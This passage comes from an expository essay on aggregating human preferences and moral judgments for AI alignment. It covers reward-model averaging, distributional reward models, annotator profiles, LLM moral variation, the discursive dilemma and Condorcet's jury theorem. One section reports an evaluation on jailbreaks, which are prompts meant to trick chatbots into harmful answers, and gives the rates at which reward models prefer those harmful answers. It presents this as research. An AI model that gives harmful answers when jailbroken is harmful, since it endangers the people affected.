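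One possible rule is to choose the summary whose least satisfied type has the highest reward. With the numbers in the table, this rule selects medium, where the lowest reward is 1. Adding 4 to all the rewards of types A and C doesn't change anyone's choices, but the lowest reward becomes 4 for short, 1 for medium and 0 for long, so the rule now selects short. A weighted sum avoids this problem because adding a constant to one type's rewards raises every response's total equally. Shirali and colleagues prove that, under weak conditions, any rule that combines the types' rewards for each response must be a weighted sum, plus perhaps a constant.

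The proof does not specify the weights. The researchers favour equal weights for everyone because unequal weights would need a strong justification, though they accept that a policymaker might have one, such as wanting to help disadvantaged people.

The proof also doesn't rule out the Borda count, which passes the test of giving the same ranking but falls outside the theorem because it scores each response by comparing it with others. The average reward is therefore the only candidate within a restricted class of rules. Preferring it to the Borda count requires a further argument, such as that the Borda count is sensitive to the mix of alternatives.

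A more serious problem is the unit of reward. The argument accounts for the fact that people's scales have no natural zero, but it assumes that everyone answers with the same amount of randomness. If types A and B answered twice as consistently as type C, their rewards would be half as large in comparable units. All three lengths would then average 0.67, and there would be no case against medium summaries.

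Shirali and colleagues themselves advise against using a model trained in this way to represent a population's preferences, even when averaging is appropriate and the estimates are sound. They see it as a decision-making tool that need not reflect people's underlying interests or values.

### What anonymous comparisons cannot reveal

Even a developer who accepts the average as the goal cannot calculate it from anonymous comparisons. The table shows two possible populations of students who compare an answer that mentions the Pell Grant with one that doesn't. Positive numbers indicate a preference for the answer that mentions it.

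| | Population 1 | Population 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Difference in reward for a quarter of students | +4 | −4 |
| Difference in reward for the other three quarters | −0.67 | +0.67 |
| Share of choices for mentioning the grant | 50% | 50% |
| Average difference in reward | +0.5 | −0.5 |

Both populations split evenly, however many students answer, but the average reward is higher for mentioning the grant in one population and for leaving it out in the other. The logistic curve flattens at the ends, so going from a mild preference to a strong one changes a person's reward a great deal but their choices much less. According to Halpern and colleagues, the average can be recovered reliably only if the chance of a choice rises in a straight line with the difference in reward.

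Siththaranjan and colleagues proved that when raters always choose the response they prefer, no algorithm can always rank responses by their average reward from anonymous comparisons. Shirali and colleagues extended the result to every model in which the chance of a choice changes continuously with the difference in reward between two responses.

They also proved that M-estimators, which fit a model by minimising its average error over the data points, cannot reliably recover the variance of preferences from anonymous comparisons. Most practical learning methods are M-estimators, but the proof does not cover other methods. As in the kidney case, one round of answers cannot show whether people waver or firmly disagree with each other.

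A rule that uses only one comparison per rater can fall far short of the best possible average reward. The work that Halpern and colleagues survey measures how much a rule can lose in the worst case, when every reward lies between 0 and 1 and raters follow the logistic formula with the difference in reward multiplied by a consistency η. For large η, the best possible average can be about η/2 times what any such rule achieves, and at least about η times what the Borda winner achieves. More consistent raters make the problem worse because their choices reveal less about how strongly they feel.

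### Two labels from the same rater

Much of this missing information becomes available if developers record which comparisons came from the same person. Suppose raters could judge the same pair twice without remembering their first answer. If all of them were indifferent, 25 percent would choose the first response both times. If half had a reward difference of +1 and half had −1, 30 percent would do so. With only one answer from each rater, 50 percent would choose the first response in either population.

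Shirali and colleagues turn this into an estimate of the variance. Let p be the chance that a random rater chooses the first response and J the chance that the same rater chooses it twice. The variance of the differences in reward is then approximately

(J − p²)/s²

where s is the slope of the logistic curve at the average difference. In the divided population J is 0.303, p is 0.5 and s is 0.25, which gives 0.85, close to the true variance of 1. The approximation fails when preferences are strong. With differences of +4 and −4, it gives 3.7 instead of 16.

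The researchers train a model on sets of two ordinary comparisons, each set from one person, and use it to predict what would happen if someone compared the same two responses twice, so no rater has to do this. They then use the estimated variance to correct direct preference optimisation, a method that trains a language model on comparisons without a separate reward model and also ranks responses by Borda count. In a small simulation with three types, the correction moved the trained model toward the responses with the highest average reward. Halpern and colleagues report a stronger result for models that add up weighted features. Under mild conditions, two comparisons per rater are enough to identify the whole distribution of types, so developers could pursue goals other than the highest average reward.

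Collecting a label from every type on every pair gives more information, but Shirali and colleagues' method uses only the comparisons where all the types agree. When types A, B and C compare a long summary with a medium one, all three choose long 6.9 percent of the time and all three choose medium 2.5 percent of the time. The ratio is e, and its logarithm, 1, is the sum of the three differences in reward (3 − 1 − 1), so the unanimous comparisons are enough to recover the average. However, the method discards the other 91 percent of comparisons in this example. The researchers proved that with more than three types, every direct method that reliably finds the best average has to discard all comparisons with any disagreement.

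The researchers tested the method on real chatbot responses with three simulated types of rater, who preferred long, short and medium-length text. A standard reward model trained on anonymous labels agreed with the average reward in 89.6 percent of test cases, and one trained on unanimous labels agreed in 93.9 percent. For direct preference optimisation, the figures were 67.4 and 71.7 percent. The gain of 4.3 points in each case does not account for the extra labelling required, because the researchers drew new simulated labels for each pair until all three types agreed. Developers could avoid this extra labelling by training a separate reward model for each type and averaging the scores, but they would have to know the types and pay to train and store several models.

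### Predicting a spread of scores

Siththaranjan and colleagues propose that a reward model should predict a distribution of scores for each response. One version predicts a mean μ and a standard deviation σ. The chance that a rater prefers response a to response b is then

P = Φ((μ_a − μ_b)/√(σ_a² + σ_b²))

where Φ is the normal curve, as in the item-response model for groups. A large σ marks a response whose value depends on something the model can't see. The method can estimate a spread from anonymous comparisons only because it assumes a normal distribution and treats the scores of two responses as independent. A second version replaces the normal curve with probabilities for a fixed list of possible scores.

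The researchers tested both versions on combined data from raters who had followed one of two instructions. Some had judged which response was more helpful, and others which was less harmful. The labels did not include which instruction the rater had followed. In the normal version, the response itself accounted for 89 percent of the variation in scores when the model was trained only on helpfulness labels, 77 percent when it was trained only on harmlessness labels, and 53 percent when it was trained on both. The drop showed that the combined data was missing information.

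They then tested the models on "jailbreaks", prompts meant to trick a chatbot into giving a harmful answer. The last row of the table scores each response by the bottom one percent of its distribution, so a response scores low if even a small part of its distribution is very low.

| Reward model | Prefers the harmful answer to a jailbreak | Picks the more helpful answer to a harmless prompt |
|---|---|---|
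| Standard, helpfulness labels | 52.4% | 72.6% |
| Standard, harmlessness labels | 3.7% | 49.5% |
| Standard, both | 25.1% | 68.2% |
| Fixed list of scores, both, scored by the mean | 32.1% | 66.2% |
| Fixed list of scores, both, scored by the bottom one percent | 13.4% | 66.2% |

The cautious scoring halved the rate of harmful choices compared with the standard model, but lowered helpfulness by two percentage points. On moral questions, the same rule would give a small group of objectors a near-veto. That may be appropriate for dangerous instructions, but it would also penalise any frank answer on a subject such as abortion, so choosing the bottom one percent is itself a moral decision.

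Zhang and colleagues tested whether reward models that predict a distribution of scores can identify pairs of responses that raters disagree about. They measured how often a model rates a randomly chosen divisive pair as more divisive than a randomly chosen pair on which people agree, so guessing scores 0.5. Reward models with a single score got between 0.40 and 0.49. Siththaranjan and colleagues' version, which predicts a normal distribution, got 0.55 and 0.57 on the two collections, but was much worse at predicting which response people preferred. Zhang and colleagues' own versions, which also learned from ties and the strength of preferences, got between 0.58 and 0.65 and predicted preferences about as well as the single-score models, but would still miss a lot of disagreement.

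### A hidden variable or a written profile for each rater

A distribution shows that people disagree about a response but not who is on which side. Another approach infers a latent variable for each rater from their earlier comparisons and gives it to the reward model along with the response, so that the same response can get different scores for different people. Poddar and colleagues developed this approach in *Personalizing Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Variational Preference Learning* (2024). Zhang and colleagues point out that such work has relied on simulated disagreements that the researchers designed themselves.

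In *Learning Moral Diversity*, Ren, Mitchell and Roughan (2026) tested models of individual annotators on real people's labels. Twenty-three trained annotators had labelled 35,108 tweets, deciding for each moral foundation whether a tweet expressed the virtue, the vice or neither. The researchers added a small set of learned numbers for each annotator to a language model. They scored its predictions from 0 to 100 with the F1 measure, which is higher when a model finds more of the right labels and adds fewer wrong ones. The model scored 62.6 without information about annotators, 66.8 with three numbers per annotator for each foundation, and 72.8 with 771.

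So a good part of the disagreement came from lasting differences between the annotators. These were not necessarily differences in values, because the annotators were judging what a tweet expressed, and some may have applied a label more readily than others. The method also needs a lot of data, and the annotators labelled more than 5,000 tweets each on average. The test used new tweets but the same annotators, so it does not show how well the model would predict a new person's labels.

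*Value Profiles for Encoding Human Variation* (Sorensen, Mishra and colleagues, 2025) represents each rater with text instead of numbers. One language model reads some of a rater's answers and writes a short description of the values that might explain them. A second model uses only the description to predict the rater's other answers. The researchers trained the second model on half of the raters and tested it on the other half. They measured how useful a description was by how much it reduced the prediction error compared with knowing nothing about the rater.

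Across four large data sets, the profiles kept more than 70 percent of the useful information in the answers the first model used to write them. They were more informative than demographic characteristics in every data set that recorded them, except a survey of American political opinion. Predicting directly from a rater's past answers was generally more accurate still, so replacing those answers with a description that people can read loses some information.

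Sorensen and colleagues also sorted raters into groups that shared a profile, which resembles a latent-class model with a written description of each class. Sorting raters into two groups kept 60 percent of the useful information about what they found toxic and 51 percent of the useful information for the opinion survey. Using eight groups worked about as well as using individual profiles on both. The groups captured much less on hate speech and moral judgments, which could mean the disagreements had more dimensions or that the method had missed the right groups.

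The moral data set provides little evidence about human disagreement in any case, because its 4,500 "raters" were values, rights and duties, such as respect for individual liberty, rather than people. The task was to predict how an action would be judged according to each one. The researchers also used profiles to simulate groups of raters and predict which questions would divide people. The simulations explained less than a fifth of the variation in agreement, but the measured agreement was itself very uncertain because each question had only about five real raters.

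Different sets of values can explain the same answers, and the model that writes a profile may pick one arbitrarily. Sorensen and colleagues warn that this could misrepresent people, and that some people may not want a company to infer their values at all. A written profile at least lets people see and correct the guess, as participants did in Wojtowicz and colleagues' experiment.

A chatbot that can adapt to each user through a latent variable or a profile may not need a common score. When it has to give everyone the same answer, such as whether it will refuse a dangerous request, the developer still has to decide how to combine the individual scores.

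### Whether language models reproduce moral disagreement

A reward model that predicts the raters' choices perfectly can still produce a chatbot that hides their disagreement. In the standard form of RLHF, the best response to the training pressure is to multiply the odds of giving answer A instead of answer B by

e^((r_A − r_B)/β)

where β is the weight of the penalty for drifting from the original model. Suppose 63 percent of raters prefer A, so that the scores differ by 0.53, and the model originally gave both answers equally often. If β is 1, it will give A 63 percent of the time, matching the raters. If β is 0.1, it will give A 99.5 percent of the time.

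Tests of moral judgment have found a similar pattern, though they do not show that this mechanism caused it. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a review, reports from a 2024 experiment that larger models come close to people's overall preferences in the Moral Machine but express them in an exaggerated, almost deterministic way. A model that always spared the younger group would agree with most visitors' choices but would not represent the quarter who spared the older group.

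Other researchers have asked models to answer as people from particular countries. In *Cultural Bias in Large Language Models*, Münker (2025) gave the second version of the Moral Foundations Questionnaire to several open models, with 50 simulated respondents for each of 19 cultural settings. Llama 3.1 8B's answers varied much less between countries than people's answers do, especially on loyalty and authority. Mistral 7B's answers varied more than Llama's but were consistently higher or lower than people's. Mistral gave reliably different answers for different countries on only two of the 36 questions, compared with 21 for Llama and 34 for Qwen 2.5 7B. Larger versions of the models were not always closer to the human answers.

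*Do Large Language Models Understand Morality Across Cultures?* (2025) also found that models showed too little variation between countries compared with the World Values Survey and a Pew survey. Some of the models were already old, including GPT-2 Large. In *Exploring Cultural Variations in Moral Judgments with Large Language Models* (2025), larger models and those trained to follow instructions often matched the surveys' national averages better. A model can correlate highly with those averages and still show too little variation between countries, because halving every country's distance from the world mean would leave the correlation unchanged.

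Models can also get the average wrong. *Differences in the Moral Foundations of Large Language Models* (2025) compared models with a nationally representative sample of American adults. Most models gave too much weight to the foundations that liberals emphasise and too little to those that conservatives emphasise, and more capable models were further from the American average.

These comparisons all concern averages or differences between countries, so they provide little direct evidence about variation within a country. *Human-like moral judgments conceal divergent motive attributions in large language models* (2026) cites earlier findings that simulated samples can compress human variation and misrepresent demographic groups. In its own study, which used a scenario about whistleblowing, five models could match people's moral judgments while attributing different motives to the whistleblower.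 A researcher who replaced human respondents with such models might get a plausible group mean but still be wrong about how much the members disagree and why they judge as they do.

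## When a group's moral judgment differs from the average of its members

Most of the models so far build a group's values from answers that people gave separately. But committees, courts and churches also reach moral judgments collectively. These judgments can differ from what most members think, even when every member votes honestly and reasons correctly.

### Three members, two conditions and one verdict

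A hypothetical hospital ethics panel has three members, Ana, Ben and Chloe. Its rules require it to approve a drug trial if, and only if, the patients can give informed consent and the likely benefits outweigh the risks.

| | Can the patients consent? | Do the benefits outweigh the risks? | Approve the trial? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | Yes | No | No |
| Ben | No | Yes | No |
| Chloe | Yes | Yes | Yes |
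| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

A majority's answers can be inconsistent even when each member's answers are consistent. For example, two out of three members may accept each condition, while two out of three reject the conclusion that follows from them. List and Pettit (2002), in *Aggregating Sets of Judgments*, call this the discursive dilemma. Legal scholars had already noticed it in courts, where three judges may have to decide whether a contract was valid, whether the defendant broke it and therefore whether the defendant is liable.

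The panel could vote on the conclusion and reject the trial, or vote on the conditions and approve it. List and Pettit also describe a more extreme case. Three workers will give up a pay rise to buy a safety device only if the danger is serious, the device works and they can bear the loss. Each worker doubts a different condition, so a majority accepts each condition, yet all three workers oppose giving up the money.

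The panel's average support is 67 percent for each condition and 33 percent for approval, and one person could consistently hold these figures as degrees of confidence. The conflict appears when the panel turns each figure into a yes or a no, which it has to do before it can act.

### Why no even-handed rule always works

Requiring a larger or smaller majority would not solve the problem. List and Pettit prove that when questions are connected as the panel's are, no procedure that meets three conditions can always produce rational group judgments. The procedure must work for every possible combination of rational individual judgments, ignore who holds which judgment, and treat all propositions alike, so that two propositions with the same supporters get the same verdict. For its judgments to be rational, the group must accept either each proposition or its negation, never both, and accept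 whatever follows from what it has accepted.

The panel example shows why. If the procedure ignores who supports a proposition and treats all propositions alike, only the number of supporters can matter. If two supporters are enough, the panel accepts that the patients can consent, that the benefits outweigh the risks and that these are not both true, which is a contradiction. If two are not enough, the panel can't accept "not both", which has two supporters, so it has to accept "both", which has one. But "both" implies that the patients can consent, which the panel can't accept because it has only two supporters.

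So a group has to give something up. It can let one person decide, or vote only on the conditions and deduce the rest. Voting on the conditions works if members agree about which questions come first, but a member who is more confident that the trial is wrong than about either condition may want to start from that judgment instead. The group could also accept only what a very large majority supports. Guaranteeing consistency among three connected propositions requires a threshold of more than two thirds, which on this panel means all three members. Nothing in the table has that much support, so the panel would have no view.

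The problem disappears if the members can stand in a row so that, for every proposition, all the supporters are on one side and all the opponents on the other. If the number of members is odd, the majority then always agrees with the person in the middle, whose judgments are consistent. A population whose answers depended on one hidden scale, with no random error, would have such an order. Ana, Ben and Chloe cannot be arranged this way because they disagree about two separate matters.

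A group can also run into the dilemma over several months. List and Pettit imagine a political party whose members vote in January to cut taxes and in June to spend more on defence. In September they have to decide whether to cut other spending. A majority may oppose those cuts, but the party can't follow that majority without reversing one of its earlier decisions or accepting a deficit.

### Whether the group's judgment is anything extra

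Suppose the panel and a second panel both vote on the conditions. The second panel also has one member who favours approval, but its other two members reject both conditions. The first panel will approve the trial and the second will refuse it, although one member in three favours approval on each. A survey of members' views on the conclusion alone would give the same result for both panels. In *Group agency and supervenience*, List and Pettit therefore argue that a group's judgment on a proposition depends on its members' whole sets of judgments, not just their judgments on that proposition.

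A group's judgment need not be anything over and above its members, even when it differs from their average. Anyone who knows the six votes on the conditions and the panel's rule can work out the verdict. *How to Be a Redundant Realist* (2012) criticises an argument in List and Pettit's later book, *Group Agency*. According to the paper, they start from two facts: groups must often believe what few of their members believe, and a group's belief about one proposition must often depend on members' attitudes to others. From these, they infer that facts about groups are not readily reducible to facts about individuals and can't be predicted from them. The paper argues that this inference is invalid. The first panel is a simple counterexample, since both facts are true of it and its verdict is still entirely predictable.

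The two sides disagree less than this suggests. In *Group agency and social ontology*, List says that social scientists often need to attribute beliefs and aims to groups, but also that group agency has "individualistic" foundations. Both sides can agree that predicting a panel's decision requires knowing its procedure as well as its members' values, and an estimate of the group mean leaves out the procedure.

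### Values that members commit to together

On a summative account, a group holds a value when all or most of its members hold it. Survey averages fit this account well. The philosopher Margaret Gilbert defends a non-summative account, on which a group holds a value when its members are jointly committed to upholding it as a body. They create this commitment by openly showing one another that they are ready to make it. Members then owe it to one another to act accordingly and may rebuke anyone who doesn't, and no member can cancel the commitment alone.

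A jointly held value need not match anyone's private view. Suppose a charity's five trustees each privately think money should go where the need is greatest, whatever the donors wanted. Each wrongly assumes the other four would be shocked by this, so they all agree at a meeting that the charity respects its donors' wishes. They cite that principle in later decisions and criticise a trustee who ignores it. On Gilbert's account, the charity values its donors' wishes, even though the average of the trustees' private answers would show the opposite.

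Some philosophers reply that these trustees have only accepted a policy, which is different from valuing something. The account is also harder to apply to a country, because most of its people have never met. Gilbert believes that large populations can make joint commitments, but the evidence for such a commitment would be what people say to each other in public and how they react when someone breaks it. The Moral Machine website recorded millions of clicks made in private, so its data can't show whether any country has made a joint commitment.

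### What people value and what they think their society expects

Real groups make the trustees' mistake too. In 1993 the psychologists Deborah Prentice and Dale Miller reported that Princeton students thought the average student was more comfortable with drinking on campus than they were. Researchers measuring a group's values could therefore get different results depending on whether they average what members value or what members think is expected of them.

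In *What Kinds of Value Motives Guide People in Their Moral Attitudes?*, Vauclair, Fischer and colleagues (2015) surveyed 1,456 university students in Brazil, Finland, Germany, Japan, New Zealand, the Philippines, Turkey and the United Kingdom. The students rated how important each of about 22 values was to them, and whether their society expected them to strive for it or left them free to choose. The researchers then calculated how far each student favoured openness to change over conserving the existing order, once for personal values and once for "prescriptive" values, meaning those the student thought society expected. Half the students rated one set of values and half rated another, so each half provides a check on the other's results.

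| Correlation between personal and prescriptive values | First set | Second set |
|---|---|---|
| Across countries | 0.85 | 0.67 |
| Across individual students | 0.13 | −0.01 |

In countries where students cared more about openness, they tended to report that their society expected it more. But a student's own values were almost unrelated to the expectations that student perceived. Vauclair and colleagues explain this by supposing that people see their society from different positions, and that these differences cancel out in the average, leaving the expectations everyone shares.

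The students also judged how wrong suicide, euthanasia, prostitution, divorce and abortion are. Those who personally favoured openness were more lenient. In models that included personal values, students' individual impressions of what society expected did not reliably predict their judgments, but the national average of those impressions did. Adding this average raised the share of variation explained by about two percentage points with each set of values.

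Vauclair and colleagues conclude that moral attitudes follow values that have the force of a social norm, rather than personal preferences, but their data are too limited to establish this. The two national averages were so closely related that the researchers could not put both into one model, so they can't tell which one matters. With only eight countries, chance alone would produce a correlation as strong as 0.67 about 7 percent of the time. The researchers acknowledge that their method overstates statistical significance because it treats students from the same country as independent. They also acknowledge that older or poorer people might show a closer link between their own values and the ones they think society prescribes.

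### The majority as evidence of moral truth

Even if an average is not the group's own judgment, it might still be a good guide to action. One reason to think so is that many people are more likely to be right than one. The French mathematician Condorcet worked out the argument for juries in 1785. Suppose eleven judges decide a question independently, and each is right 60 percent of the time. The chance that exactly k of them are right is

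C(11, k) × 0.6^k × 0.4^(11−k)

where C(11, k) is the number of ways to choose k judges from eleven. A correct majority needs at least six. The chances for six, seven, eight, nine, ten and eleven correct judges add up to about 75 percent. With 101 such judges, the majority would be right about 98 percent of the time.

The argument also bears on the ethics panel's choice of procedure. Suppose each member judges each condition correctly 70 percent of the time, and their errors are independent. If the trial meets both conditions, voting on the conditions gives the correct verdict 61 percent of the time, and voting on the conclusion 49 percent. If the trial meets only one condition, voting on the conditions is correct 83 percent of the time, and voting on the conclusion 89 percent. A panel more worried about approving a bad trial than refusing a good one would have a reason to vote on the conclusion.

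Moral opinions are seldom independent, however. If all eleven judges learned their answer from the same teacher, the majority is right 60 percent of the time, as often as one judge. Judges may also share a prejudice on only some subjects. Suppose each is right 70 percent of the time on four fifths of questions, but only 20 percent of the time on the rest because of a shared bias. Each is still right 60 percent of the time overall. The majority of eleven is right about 74 percent of the time, almost as often as without the bias, but it is wrong on 99 percent of the questions where the bias operates. Adding judges makes those errors more certain, and no crowd of such judges can be right more than 80 percent of the time.

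Nobody can test for this by checking moral judges against an answer sheet, and cultural consensus theory would count their shared bias as competence.

The argument also assumes there is a single moral truth for the judges to find. If what is right depends on a community's way of life, six judges from one community and five from another may all be correct about their own community. A vote of six to five would show only how many judges each community sent. If there is no moral truth at all, it is meaningless to say that a judge is "right 60 percent of the time."

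### Fair principles without agreement on the truth

The other defence of the aggregate is that it is a fair compromise, which does not require the majority to be right. Gabriel (2020), a philosopher at the AI company DeepMind, makes the general case for putting fairness first in *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment*. He argues that AI systems should be governed by fair principles, rather than by an attempt to find the true moral theory and build it into machines.

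His first reason is that no existing theory is likely to contain the whole truth about morality, since the main Western ones all have implications that seem clearly wrong or leave too much undecided. His second is that even someone who had found the truth probably couldn't convince everyone else. He takes this from the philosopher John Rawls, who held that reasonable people will go on disagreeing about how to live. Building a powerful technology on one doctrine would therefore impose that doctrine on people who reject it.

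For the same reason, Gabriel rejects MacAskill's approach to moral uncertainty. People who use it must still justify their credences in moral theories to others who reasonably hold different ones.

Gabriel suggests three fairer ways to choose principles. The first is to look for principles that people might already agree on for different reasons, as many do on human rights. Agreement is broad on rights against violence but much weaker on rights to goods such as health care. The second is to ask what people would choose if they did not know their own beliefs or place in society. He thinks they would want AI to be safe and might insist that it benefit the worst off. The third is to combine people's actual views through voting and public discussion.

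Voting treats people as equals and lets more of them live under rules they have endorsed. It can also make a decision legitimate because people have actively approved it. These are better reasons for voting on principles than for averaging survey answers. Visitors to the Moral Machine, for example, never agreed to be bound by their combined answers. Gabriel also points out that adding up preferences ignores how benefits and burdens are distributed, and that the impossibility results of social choice theory rule out a perfect method.

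The case for fairness assumes that people are free and equal, which some moral traditions reject, so it is not morally neutral either. It also doesn't protect people from a mistake that almost everyone shares. Gabriel points out that people in the past accepted serious injustices, and warns against tying AI too closely to present-day morality.

### Asking which values are wiser

In *What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?*, Klingefjord, Lowe and Edelman (2024) propose a method that tries to leave room for moral progress. They write that averaging chooses "the fat middle of wisdom, rather than the forward edge". They object that it discards the contexts in which values apply and ignores how people's values improve as they learn.

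A value here means a set of things a person pays attention to when choosing and cares about for their own sake. Someone picking a restaurant for a reunion with an old friend might look for one that is open and one that is quiet enough for an intimate talk. Only the second is a value in this sense. One value is wiser than another in a given context if a person who learns to choose by it no longer needs the other, for instance because it makes clear what was important about the other all along.

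The researchers recruited 500 Americans, representative by age, sex and political affiliation. Each participant picked one of three questions a user might ask a chatbot: one from a Christian girl considering an abortion, one from a parent whose son wouldn't do his homework, and one about the weapons used in the riot at the US Capitol on January 6, 2021. A chatbot based on GPT-4 interviewed the participant about what should matter in the answer and summarised the result on a "values card". GPT-4 then wrote stories about people who moved from one value to another. Participants read three of these stories and said whether the person in each had become wiser.

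When a majority of participants agreed that a person had become wiser by moving from one value to another, the researchers drew an arrow from the first value to the second. The resulting "moral graph" had 85 values and 100 arrows. On the parenting question, for example, participants judged it wiser to spark a child's curiosity than to instil discipline, because both aim at a sense of achievement and curiosity serves that aim better. To find the leading values, the researchers used PageRank, Google's method for ranking web pages. A value scores highly if arrows lead to it from other high-scoring values, so it can rank first without many direct votes.

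Klingefjord and colleagues tested whether this brings out relevant experience. They found 60 interviews in which participants said they had had or considered an abortion. The most common value in those interviews, "Informed Autonomy", rose in the PageRank ranking as the researchers added more participants' judgments, but fell slightly in a count of direct votes. The test covers one value on one question, and that value came up in only about 13 of the interviews. Treating these participants as experts is also a moral choice, which someone who considers abortion wrong might dispute.

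In a survey afterwards, 89.1 percent of participants felt well represented. The researchers also showed participants their own value beside one that others had judged wiser and one they had judged less wise, and 89 percent said their value's position was fair. In an appendix, the researchers say these 89 percent endorsed the wiser value over their own. That would be a much stronger result, because a person can think their value's position is fair and still believe they were right.

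The researchers worry most about the stories their method uses, because they instructed GPT-4 to make each change of values look like a plausible gain in wisdom and don't know how far a persuasive story can sway people. They also doubt whether the results would carry over to very different cultures. When they published the study, they had not yet trained a model on the graph.

Some of the agreement may come from how the interviews define a value. One participant began by writing that abortion is murder. Her card said instead that ChatGPT should help users adhere to their religious beliefs. She objected that encouraging Muslims or Buddhists in their faith would violate her own, and accepted the card only for fellow Christians. The chatbot thanked her and ended the interview, and the published transcript shows no change to the card. The leading value in that part of the graph emphasises personal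 conscience. Her original claim, which is what people disagree about, appears in neither the card nor that value.

The graph contained only one small cycle, a path of arrows that leads from a value back to itself. The researchers take this as a sign that people's judgments of wisdom are consistent with one another. But 85 values form 3,570 pairs, and the arrows connect fewer than 3 percent of them, so cycles had little opportunity to appear. Each arrow also rests on few judgments, because 500 people read three stories each, which gives an average of at most 15 judgments per arrow.

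The method still relies on majorities, because each arrow depends on one. If most participants share a prejudice, they may see a move toward it as a gain in wisdom, and PageRank's scores will then reflect their mistake. Klingefjord and colleagues accept that some conflicts are about power and have no wiser value that both sides could endorse. For those cases, they suggest training separate models for different people or holding a vote.
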